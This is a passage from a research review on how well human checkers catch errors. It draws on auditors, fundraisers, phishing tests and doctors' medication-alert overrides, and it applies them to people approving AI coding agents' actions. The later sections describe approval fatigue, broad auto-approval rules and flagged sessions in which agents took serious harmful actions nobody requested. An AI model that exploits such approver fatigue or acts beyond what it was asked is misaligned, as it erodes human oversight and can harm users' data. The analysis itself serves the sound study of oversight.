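Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much the backchecks contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite the backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

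When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which hints that the bonus mattered. But the researchers had also just shown the auditors how the bonus formula scored their first-year readings, so some of the jump may have come from feedback rather than money. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants when engineers had recently backchecked one of their clients there, but not at new-system plants, where they already expected visits. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative.

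A companion report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describes a second trial, in which the regulator increased its own inspections of some factories from roughly two to four a year. The inspectors found more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a penalty. These results were preliminary. The best estimate was a fall in pollution of about 0.1 standard deviations, so the inspections may have had a small effect that the trial couldn't detect.

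### Fundraisers who invented pledges

An experiment at an American fundraising company isolates the effect of better checking. The company had 16 call centers that phoned people to ask for charitable donations. Callers earned a salary plus a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges. The company paid the bonus before the donations arrived, so a caller could earn more by claiming pledges nobody had made. To discourage this, the company called back a share of the supposed donors and deducted any false pledges it found from the caller's bonus.

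*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyzes what happened when the company tried to save money on these checks. In June 1994 the company began calling back 25% of pledges at four centers but told the callers and their supervisors about only some of the results. To the callers, it looked as if the company was checking 0%, 2%, 5% or 10% of pledges, depending on the center. The company could therefore measure cheating that the callers believed nobody had noticed.

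A pledge counted as suspicious if the phone number was disconnected or the supposed donor denied having pledged. On average there were about 2 suspicious pledges for every 100 that donors confirmed. The table covers all 16 centers and includes the 60 weeks before the experiment, when the company had already cut its checks from 25% to 15% and then to 10%.

| Share of pledges that callers could tell the company was checking | Extra suspicious pledges per 100 confirmed ones, compared with 25% checking |
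|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1.9 |
| 2% | 0.6 |
| 0% | 3.1 |

The figures for 10% and 15% could easily be due to chance. The order of the 2% and 5% rows is odd, and in the four experimental centers alone the increase at 5% was only 0.8. The jump when checking seemed to stop altogether is clearer and came quickly. At the center with no visible checks, the suspicious pledges found among surveyed callers rose from 81 to 124 in a week. Pledges that failed because the donor changed their mind fell from 40 to 27 over the same week, so bad luck doesn't explain the rise.

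Most callers didn't take advantage of the change. Of the 39 surveyed at that center, only 16 had more suspicious pledges the next week. Across the experiment, the median caller had almost none in a typical week, while the caller at the 95th percentile had between about 3 and 10. An organization that cuts back on re-review might similarly see no change in its typical approver but a large change in a few, so it should look at the worst results as well as the average.

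Attitudes to the employer seem to explain who held back better than fear of losing the job does. Callers who thought it would be hard to find similar work responded more strongly to getting away with false pledges than those who thought it would be easy. Among callers with a below-average opinion of the company, each suspicious pledge that it failed to report was associated with 1.6 more the following week, compared with 0.9 among the others. Nagin and colleagues suggest that many people would feel bad about cheating an employer they considered fair.

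That is plausible, but nobody assigned attitudes at random, and people inclined to cheat may also be inclined to resent their employer. Some of the honest callers had few pledges for the company to deduct at any level of checking, so they may have stayed honest simply because they never noticed that the deductions had stopped.

### Training after a failed test

A simulated phishing email is a planted test. It imitates a message meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link, but its link is harmless, and people pass by not clicking it. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an employer responds to failures with training. UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, sent one such email a month for eight months to 19,789 employees, using ten different messages.

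The hospital divided the employees at random into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw training, which was either a plain page or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email. Anyone who clicked in the fifth group saw only an error message that didn't mention phishing.

Training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, but the choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. An organization that sent the vacation email first and the password email later could conclude that its training had worked well even if nobody had learned anything. The same mistake is possible with planted requests if their difficulty changes from month to month.

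The effect was small partly because few people used the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than people who received one but didn't finish it. They may have learned something, or people willing to finish an exercise may be more careful. Ho and colleagues favor the first explanation, because people who finished the plain pages did no better. But an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish, so the people who finish one may also be more conscientious.

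The results also help answer a question from the experiment on Claude Code's testers, whether failures come from a careless minority or from everyone. By the eighth month, 56% of the hospital's employees had failed at least once, and 3.5% had failed four or more times. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for any given email, about 65% would have failed at least once and fewer than 1% four or more times. Some employees were therefore more prone to failing than others, but most failed at least once. Training only those who fail this month's test leaves out many who will fail a later one.

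All five groups received the tests, so the trial measures the value of the training but not of the testing. The error page may have made some people in the untrained group suspicious, which would make training look slightly less useful than it is. The hospital had promised that results wouldn't affect anyone's job, so the trial can't show what effect penalties would have.

### What changed people's behavior

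Detection seems to work best when consequences follow soon. Fundraisers lost money the same week a false pledge was discovered, and they cheated more when these losses stopped. A Gujarat factory that failed an extra inspection faced only a distant threat of closure, and pollution didn't clearly fall. The settings differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it favors telling approvers about a missed request within days rather than at a yearly review.

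Pay can help or hurt, depending on what it rewards. The bonus in Gujarat rewarded agreement with an independent measurement, and accuracy probably improved. The fundraisers' bonus rewarded claimed pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, a later field experiment with more than 80 call-center workers, found that paying people by relative performance raised productivity but caused considerable cheating and sabotage. Gujarat's bonus also depended on how auditors ranked against one another, but an auditor couldn't easily affect what the engineers measured. An organization that ranks approvers by their scores on planted tests would need to protect those scores from interference by colleagues, who could mislead each other about which requests are tests when competing for a bonus.

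Only the Gujarat trial changed who chose the checker, and it always made other changes at the same time. Still, the old system there shows what can happen when checkers depend on the people they check for future work. Auditors misreported on a large scale despite formal safeguards, including a ban on auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and the threat of losing their licenses. Letting requesters choose their approvers could create a similar problem, even if no money changes hands.

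Instruction has the weakest support. Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently employees had taken their annual security course and how often they clicked on phishing links. They also cite a smaller study by Lain and colleagues in which training worked no better than an email warning of consequences for future failures. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study of coding agents improved much more after receiving feedback, but they were volunteers concentrating on a short set of tasks, while the hospital staff in Ho and colleagues' study could close the training page and get back to work.

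Much of this may depend on whether people know they are doing something wrong. Auditors who invent readings and fundraisers who invent pledges know it, so checks and money can change their decisions. A hospital employee who falls for a convincing email doesn't know, and a bonus can make that person look harder but can't provide the knowledge they lack. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading is more like the auditor, while one who reads a plausible request and misjudges it is more like the hospital employee and probably needs better information on the screen.

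### How closely they resemble approvers

Like approvers, Gujarat's auditors judged the conduct of people who wanted a favorable answer. But the auditors were much easier to check. About 3 in 10 of their readings under the old system falsely showed compliance, so ten backchecks would expose about three false readings. Finding three bad approvals by Tom, the invented approver who misses 90% of bad requests, would take about 660 re-reviews. Duflo and colleagues note that backchecks could replace secret tests like Rahman's because pollution varies on its own. Bad requests are usually too rare for backchecks to replace secret tests of approvers. The engineers could also measure a factory's smoke again ten days later, but a deleted table may no longer be there to check.

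The fundraisers created the records, and the staff who phoned the donors checked them, so the fundraisers' behavior is better evidence about people who submit requests than about people who approve them. It applies to approvers mainly where an approval amounts to a claim to have reviewed the request, which an approver can fake just as a fundraiser can fake a pledge.

The hospital employees' task was the most similar to an approver's, because they made quick judgments about mostly harmless messages while trying to do something else. But employees could easily and safely ignore an email, and those who never opened it passed the test, whereas an approver who ignores a request holds up the work. This difference may partly explain why hospital staff clicked on only about 13% of the planted emails, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the planted commands.

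An organization could adapt the fundraising company's design to its own approvers by giving every team the same number of planted requests but telling some teams about all of their misses and others about only a few. If the teams told about all of their misses then caught more planted requests, the organization would know the feedback was helping. Because the planted requests are harmless, withholding some of the results wouldn't leave a real mistake uncorrected.

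## Clinical records of overridden medication alerts

Hospitals log what doctors do when software warns them about a prescription. These logs contain millions of decisions, and researchers have re-reviewed samples to find out which were mistakes. The logs also help explain why people stop responding to prompts, which may be because too many arrive at once or because people have seen the same ones too often.

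### The doctor wrote the order

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's record and a database of drug risks. If it finds a recorded allergy, a dangerous combination with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys, it shows an alert. The doctor can change or cancel the order, or override the alert. Many systems ask the doctor to pick a reason for the override from a menu or type one in.

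Overriding a medication alert resembles approving an agent's action because a quick click, often in the middle of other work, lets a possibly harmful action go ahead. But the doctor wrote the order, so in maker-checker terms the doctor is the maker and the software is a checker that the doctor can overrule. People may well be more willing to stand by their own decision than to approve someone else's. The approver most like the doctor is the person who gave the agent its task and wants it finished.

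Doctors also tend to have information the software lacks, such as that the patient has taken the drug for years without trouble. An AI agent often has more information than its approver, because it has read the files and the approver sees only a command or a summary. Medication alerts appear only when the software has found a possible problem, whereas many approval prompts appear for every action of a certain type. An approver who says yes to almost everything may therefore have had no warning that anything was wrong.

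### What an override rate leaves out

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% in 23 studies. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, and the share was far lower for some types of alert. The table shows five results from the review. Its last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that the experts judged inappropriate.

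| Alerts and setting | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several types, hospital inpatients | 96.2% | 84.5% | 15 |
| Dose, intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10 |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 |
| Drug interactions, outpatients | 60.2% | 12.0% | 53 |
| Duplicate drugs, hospital inpatients | 51.9% | 98.0% | 1 |

Doctors in the first row overrode nearly every alert, yet they made far fewer wrong overrides per 100 alerts than the outpatient doctors, who overrode 60% of interaction alerts. The studies used different criteria, so small differences between them mean little, but these differences are large.

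Poor alerts often cause high override rates. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share is probably higher for alerts in general. Other alerts misfire because of their design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts doctors to check a new patient's home medications. It goes off if the doctor opens that part of the record before the pharmacist has finished with it.

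The share of overrides that were appropriate can also mislead. If 90% of alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides every alert without reading it will be right 90% of the time. Subtracting this share from 100% doesn't give the miss rate, which is the share of relevant alerts that the doctor overrode, because the miss rate also depends on how many of the heeded alerts were relevant.

The table gives enough information about interaction alerts to calculate a minimum miss rate. Out of 100 alerts, the outpatient doctors wrongly overrode 53 and heeded about 40. If all 40 deserved attention, the doctors missed 53 of 93 important alerts, or 57%. If some of the 40 were false alarms, the miss rate was higher. For duplicate-drug alerts, the same calculation gives a miss rate of at least 2%, which is almost uninformative because the 48 alerts the doctors heeded may all have been worthless.

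### How reviewers judged the overrides

The research teams first wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, published studies and the experience of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. They revised the criteria until everyone agreed. Reviewers, most often pharmacists, then compared the doctor's stated reason with the patient's chart. For example, if a doctor had overridden a dose alert with the reason "will monitor as recommended", the reviewers checked whether that was acceptable for the drug and the patient. They settled disagreements by discussion.

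Reviewers agreed closely in each study that reported their agreement, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. The simulated reviewers of agent actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity* had no shared criteria and reached a kappa of only 0.52. Written criteria probably explain much of the difference, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to re-review approvals.

Reviewers who share a rulebook can agree with one another and still differ from another team. In two intensive care studies by Wong and colleagues, reviewers judged 27% and 87.5% of overridden kidney alerts appropriate. For alerts about drugs that are risky for elderly patients, the difference was reversed, at 57% and 14.3%. The patients, the alerts or the criteria may have changed between the studies. An organization that compares its approvers across years or departments would have to keep the criteria fixed and, ideally, have the reviewers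 judge some of the old cases again.

Chart review also depends on what somebody wrote down. Poly and colleagues note that nothing confirmed that doctors who promised to monitor a patient knew of the danger or did any monitoring. The stated reasons may also be insincere. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), one of the 20 junior doctors interviewed said that nobody knew how to answer the alerts correctly: "So you just choose something that makes sense". In two Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found no recorded reason for 37.7%. Asking approvers of AI agents to give a reason for every approval could easily produce the same mix of blanks and plausible menu choices.

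Re-reviewing overrides still finds far more mistakes than re-reviewing the same number of most other approvals would. If 10% of overrides are wrong, an expert who reads 200 of them will find about 20 mistakes. The same expert would find about one among 200 approvals by Tom, the invented approver who misses 90% of bad requests. Much of this gap exists because the software has already picked out the orders most likely to be wrong. An organization could get a similar advantage by using a program to flag suspicious requests and re-reviewing the flagged ones that its approvers let through.

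### Overrides and harm to patients

Inappropriate overrides appear to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. Poly and colleagues report that one of the intensive-care studies, by Wong and colleagues, found 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After statistical adjustment, the odds of such an event were about six times as high with inappropriate overrides, and patients stayed in intensive care about two days longer. A separate study of dose alerts found 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

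This is good evidence that the reviewers' judgments reflect real risk, though the sixfold figure probably overstates the harm that the overrides caused. It includes potential events, and an override that exposes a patient to unnecessary danger is almost by definition a potential event. Very sick patients also receive riskier drugs and stay longer, regardless of how their doctors respond to alerts. And if the reviewers could see that a patient had come to harm, they may have judged the override more severely.

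Even so, at least five out of six inappropriate overrides led to no recorded event. Slight and colleagues estimated a lower rate of harm nationally. By their estimate, American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014, and about 5.5 million of those overrides were inappropriate. These led to roughly 196,600 adverse drug events, or one for every 28 inappropriate overrides. A hospital that waited for injuries before questioning a doctor's overrides would miss most of the mistakes, and so would a company that judged its approvers by incidents.

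### Too many alerts, or too familiar

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate two meanings of "alert fatigue" in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is cognitive overload, when so much arrives at once that people can't pick out what matters. The other is desensitization, when an alert works best while it is new and loses its effect over weeks or months. Anthropic and Perplexity worry about this second kind, also called habituation, in users of AI agents. Overloaded people need fewer alerts, but the remedy for desensitization is to remove old alerts or change how they look.

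Ancker and colleagues analyzed three and a half years of records from community clinics in and around New York City. The 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received about 1.6 million alerts. Roughly 330,000 were warnings about allergies and drug interactions. The other 1.27 million were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record.

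Clinicians differed widely in how many reminders they accepted. The median clinician accepted 19.4%, a quarter accepted less than 11.8%, and another quarter accepted more than 28.5%. They differed little on drug alerts, with the median clinician accepting almost none and three quarters accepting no more than 0.3%.

Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, so a clinician who would accept 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept about 14% at four and 10% at five. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

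Both results fit the overload explanation, but the 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians with one another, so it doesn't show how one clinician responds on a day with more reminders. Suppose every clinician has time to act on a fixed number of reminders per visit, however many appear. Going from the median of 3.2 reminders to 4.2 would then cut the acceptance rate by 24%, because the same number of acceptances is divided by more reminders. The study's 95% interval, 18% to 40%, includes that figure, so the data are compatible with clinicians who act on as many reminders as before and skip the rest. Such a capacity limit would still be a good reason to send fewer reminders, but it wouldn't show that extra reminders make people careless about each one.

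Ignoring reminders could also cause repeats, if a reminder that a clinician ignores comes back at the next visit. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% for those who had accepted it. For drug alerts the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Much of this may be clinicians standing by an earlier decision about a patient whose condition hadn't changed.

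One result doesn't fit the overload explanation. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders, at nearly twice the rate for each additional drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this, such as having patients who take many drugs.

They found no sign that clinicians with more visits in a year were less likely to accept alerts. But a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed someone is at a given moment, since a part-time doctor with few visits a year may have very crowded days. The result is therefore compatible with both the fall in Claude Code testers' catch rate within a session and clinicians' own reports. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians said they were more likely to click through alerts during urgent tasks such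 as writing admission orders.

The test for desensitization was much smaller. It checked whether 46 clinicians accepted six new reminders less often after the first months. Acceptance fell clearly for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. The test included no drug alerts, and acceptance of those was so low that it could hardly have fallen further. The clinics had also used the same record system since 2003. If clinicians had stopped reading pop-ups years before the study began, acceptance of a new reminder in the same format might have started low and stayed there.

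### A rise after one year in Seoul

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors for 18 months at a Seoul hospital that introduced a new record system in 2016. The doctors received 2.7 million medication alerts and overrode 61.9% of them. The override rate began trending upward at month 12. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

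The increase varied widely among doctors. A quarter of them had an increase of less than 1.5 points or no increase at all, while another quarter had one of more than 9.3 points. The increase was larger among trainees and recently qualified specialists (fellows) than among senior faculty, and larger among doctors who received many alerts than among those who received few.

Desensitization would produce such a rise, but so could other causes. The hospital's software also issued more alerts after the first year, so overload is a possible cause. Doctors may also have learned which alerts were worthless, in which case the extra overrides were an improvement. Cha and colleagues didn't judge whether overrides were appropriate, so we can't tell from their data whether doctors were judging alerts better or paying less attention to them. The whole hospital started using the new system at the same time,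 so the effect of anything else that changed there in mid-2017 would look like an effect of experience.

Unusually, the alerts appeared as a line of text under the prescription, and doctors could continue without clicking anything. An override meant only that the doctor had left the order unchanged, so some doctors may never have noticed the alert. The alerts at the New York clinics, by contrast, interrupted the clinician's work.

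Ancker and colleagues mention one study that did find a steady decline. Doctors' response rate to alerts inviting them to refer patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. There is little other evidence. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) included 67 papers, none of which had set out to follow changes over time. It excluded another 196 that didn't state how long the system had been in use.

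A company about to introduce approval prompts could get a clearer answer by starting its teams at different times, in random order. It could then plant the same kinds of request, on the same day, among approvers who have used the prompts for a year and colleagues who started last month. If the more experienced approvers miss more of the planted requests, experience is the likely cause.

### Junior and senior doctors

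*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that senior doctors in the emergency department of the same Seoul hospital overrode a smaller share of alerts than junior doctors. Residents overrode 64.2% of alerts, fellows 61.1% and faculty 55.9%. After adjustment for the severity of the patient's condition, the main complaint and the type of alert, the odds of an override were still 27% lower for faculty than for residents. The study covers the same months as the one by Cha and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence.

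The 357 residents received about 260 alerts each over the 18 months, while the 100 faculty members received about 17 each. Alert volume or familiarity could therefore explain the difference as well as inexperience could.

Authority may matter too. A junior doctor often enters an order that a senior doctor has already decided on. One junior doctor told Newton and colleagues in the 2026 interviews, "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it". Being more careful might not help much, because the junior doctor may not feel free to change the order. An approver whose manager has already promised the result to a client is in much the same position. Making it easy for that approver to refuse a bad request would do more good than training them to spot one.

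Profession made a larger relative difference in New York, where nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, though both groups rarely did (0.9% and 0.2%). Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or rely more on the software because they have less training in pharmacology. Accepting more alerts isn't necessarily better, since a clinician who obeys an irrelevant warning may deprive a patient of a useful drug.

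### Dismissed in under three seconds

Viewing times seem to measure attention more directly. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) timed 1,152 doctors in Singapore as they responded to an alert about urinary catheters, which can cause infections when left in too long. The alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record of a patient whose catheter had been in for an extended period. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert, which came back the next time the doctor opened the record.

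Doctors dismissed 91.2% of the 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one second. The alert's 18-word sentence about infections takes about 4.5 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so doctors can't have read it properly most of the time.

Doctors didn't necessarily need to read the alert, because its sentence was always the same and the average patient set off about 35 alerts. A doctor who opened the record to look up a blood test might also have planned to deal with the catheter later. The time spent on an alert measures whether the doctor read the text, but the decision depended on the patient.

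Doctors' average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at their first alert to 2.4 seconds at their sixtieth. This looks like desensitization, or at least growing familiarity. Some of the fall may come from a change in which doctors were being measured, since those who dealt with the alert properly saw it less often and were less likely to reach a sixtieth.

Wang and colleagues think habit is a large part of the explanation, and they used a simple formula to measure it. Each doctor starts with a habit strength H of 0, and after every alert it changes to

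H + α × (a − H)

where a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast habits form. With α = 0.05, twenty dismissals in a row bring H to 0.64 and sixty bring it to 0.95. A single proper response then lowers it only to about 0.91. When a doctor's H was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on the value of α. The pattern held from interns to senior specialists.

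H is a weighted average of the doctor's past dismissals, with recent ones counting most. It would therefore predict the next dismissal whenever the reasons for dismissing persist, such as a run of patients who do need their catheters. Wang and colleagues ruled out some of these explanations by comparing each doctor with themselves and adjusting for the number of earlier alerts about the same patient. They acknowledge that their data can't prove that habit causes dismissals.

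People look at alerts for longer when they choose when to open them. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that waited in a list until a primary-care doctor opened them. In 34% of cases, the doctor went straight from the alert to the patient's record. In the others, the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. Opening the evidence is probably a better sign of attention than time on the screen, and it is easy to log. For example, the log could show whether an approver looked at a database table before agreeing to let an agent delete it.

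### Better measures than the override rate

Recent work has moved away from treating overrides as a measure of fatigue. Newton and colleagues conclude from their 2026 interviews that override rates and response times, even together, are not enough to measure fatigue. Some doctors recognized an alert at a glance, dismissed it and didn't feel tired at all, while others found it exhausting to spend a long time on a confusing alert. Some doctors also said that an alert they overrode had usefully made them think.

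Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, likewise warn against equating an override with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. They advise managers to consider together measures such as how many alerts each person receives, how many call for action, why people override alerts and what happens to the patients afterwards.

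*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) keeps the older view, which includes high override rates in the definition of alert fatigue. By that definition, doctors who routinely override useless alerts are fatigued however attentive they are, and researchers can't use override rates to test whether fatigue leads to mistakes.

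Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their fatigue as well as reading the logs. Asking would help find alerts that people can't interpret. It is less likely to reveal who is making mistakes, given how confident the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were about code they had failed to fix. The interviewees were also volunteers, all junior doctors, and nobody compared their accounts with what they had clicked.

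Removing bad alerts is often the easiest improvement. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant alerts were removed. The drop doesn't prove that the pharmacists paid more attention, because removing alerts that people nearly always override lowers the rate by itself. To find out, the hospital would have to check whether they now heeded more of the important alerts that remained.

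The same problem affects feedback to individual doctors. A doctor who learns only that her override rate is above average can lower it by obeying more alerts, including the wrong ones. Showing her some overrides that reviewers had judged inappropriate, with the evidence from the chart, would be more useful. Using such reviews to rank doctors would take a lot of work. If a doctor's true share of inappropriate overrides is 10%, a sample of 50 would usually give an estimate between about 2% and 18%, and even reviewing 50 for each of the 993 doctors in Seoul would mean reading nearly 50,000 charts.

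## Records of people approving AI agents' actions

Hospital reviewers could judge an override because the patient's chart showed what the doctor had known and often what happened next. People who supervise coding agents make huge numbers of similar decisions, but the companies that hold records of these decisions have published little more than totals.

### Prompts and plans

The most detailed totals come from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which ask about single actions such as running a command. Claude Code can also write a plan for a whole task and ask the user to accept it before starting work. Users rejected 39% of those plans. Anthropic suggests that many people click through prompts reflexively but review plans more carefully.

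The gap does show that Claude Code's users are willing to say no. But they could give each step of a plan exactly as much thought as they give a prompt and still reject far more plans, because a plan contains many steps. If users object to 3% of steps and a plan has 16 of them, the chance that they object to at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%.

Anthropic doesn't say how long plans are, and objections to different steps aren't really independent, so this is only an illustration.

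Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for a better one. A user who has already corrected the plan has less to object to afterwards, and may have good reason to approve nearly every prompt that follows. A plan shows the direction of the work much better than a single command does. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because it had chosen a poor approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

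In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that approval software let people specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach, which would make the two rejection rates easier to compare. A more direct test would show half the users a dangerous step in a plan and the other half the same step in a prompt.

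Approval rates are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives the approval rate as 93%. If both figures count the same thing, refusals fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Users may have become used to approving actions, the agent may have improved, or the more critical users may have switched to another mode.

According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a separate Anthropic study found that experienced users relied more on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often. An approval rate doesn't count those interruptions, so a user who approves every prompt may still be watching the agent.

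### Approvals given in advance

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. An agent can write a Python script that does almost anything, so the second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first. If these are shares of all active users, as their total of 48% suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

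62% of users had at some point turned approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with approval prompts bypassed. Nobody approves individual actions in the bypassed sessions, so there is no approver to audit.

The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still see. One click on "don't ask again" can authorize thousands of later commands but would appear in a log of answers to prompts as a single decision. Auditors should review an approver's settings as well as their decisions. Someone who refuses 5% of prompts but lets all Python code run without a prompt may be a weaker check than a colleague who reviews every action and refuses 1%.

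Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. Software that offers to "always allow" an action after several approvals could turn approvals given out of fatigue into a permanent rule.

Uninformative prompts probably contribute too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and filesystems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. One routine-looking prompt asked to run a setup script, and approving it authorized whatever code the script contained. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble, because people rarely report sessions that went well.

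### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the outcomes of manual approval with those of auto mode, its automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to data use. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For example, deleting rows from a database in live use would score 7 for severity.

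Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. It is tempting to conclude that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half, but the percentages depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. In this invented example, the two modes are equally dangerous:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
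|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if a dangerous action still causes a flag when auto mode blocks it, which would add to the flagged total without adding any harm. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag or how many sessions each mode had. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions less often, the percentages understate the true benefit.

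Users also choose their mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and anyone who follows that advice will do more dangerous work under manual approval. That work can cause harm that a hobby project can't, such as deleting a company's customer records. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, which is somewhat reassuring. But the lower levels aren't independent evidence if they also include all the more serious cases, as "7 or more" does.

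A person also may not have approved each harmful action in the manual sessions, because some actions may have run under one of the broad rules described above. The 6.3% therefore measures how manual mode performs with all its shortcuts, not how often approvers make mistakes. Randomly delaying the switch to auto mode for some accounts, then counting serious harm across all sessions, would have given a much cleaner comparison.

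### Reviewers who become more approving

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a record of individual approvers. It covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers could approve a change, request corrections or just comment, so their approval rates are much lower than those for permission prompts.

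Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

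Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, partly because the people whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code would also raise approval rates and reduce comments, since reviewers would have less to correct. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They also could not measure reading time. The typical delay between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but submissions probably spent most of that time waiting in the queue.

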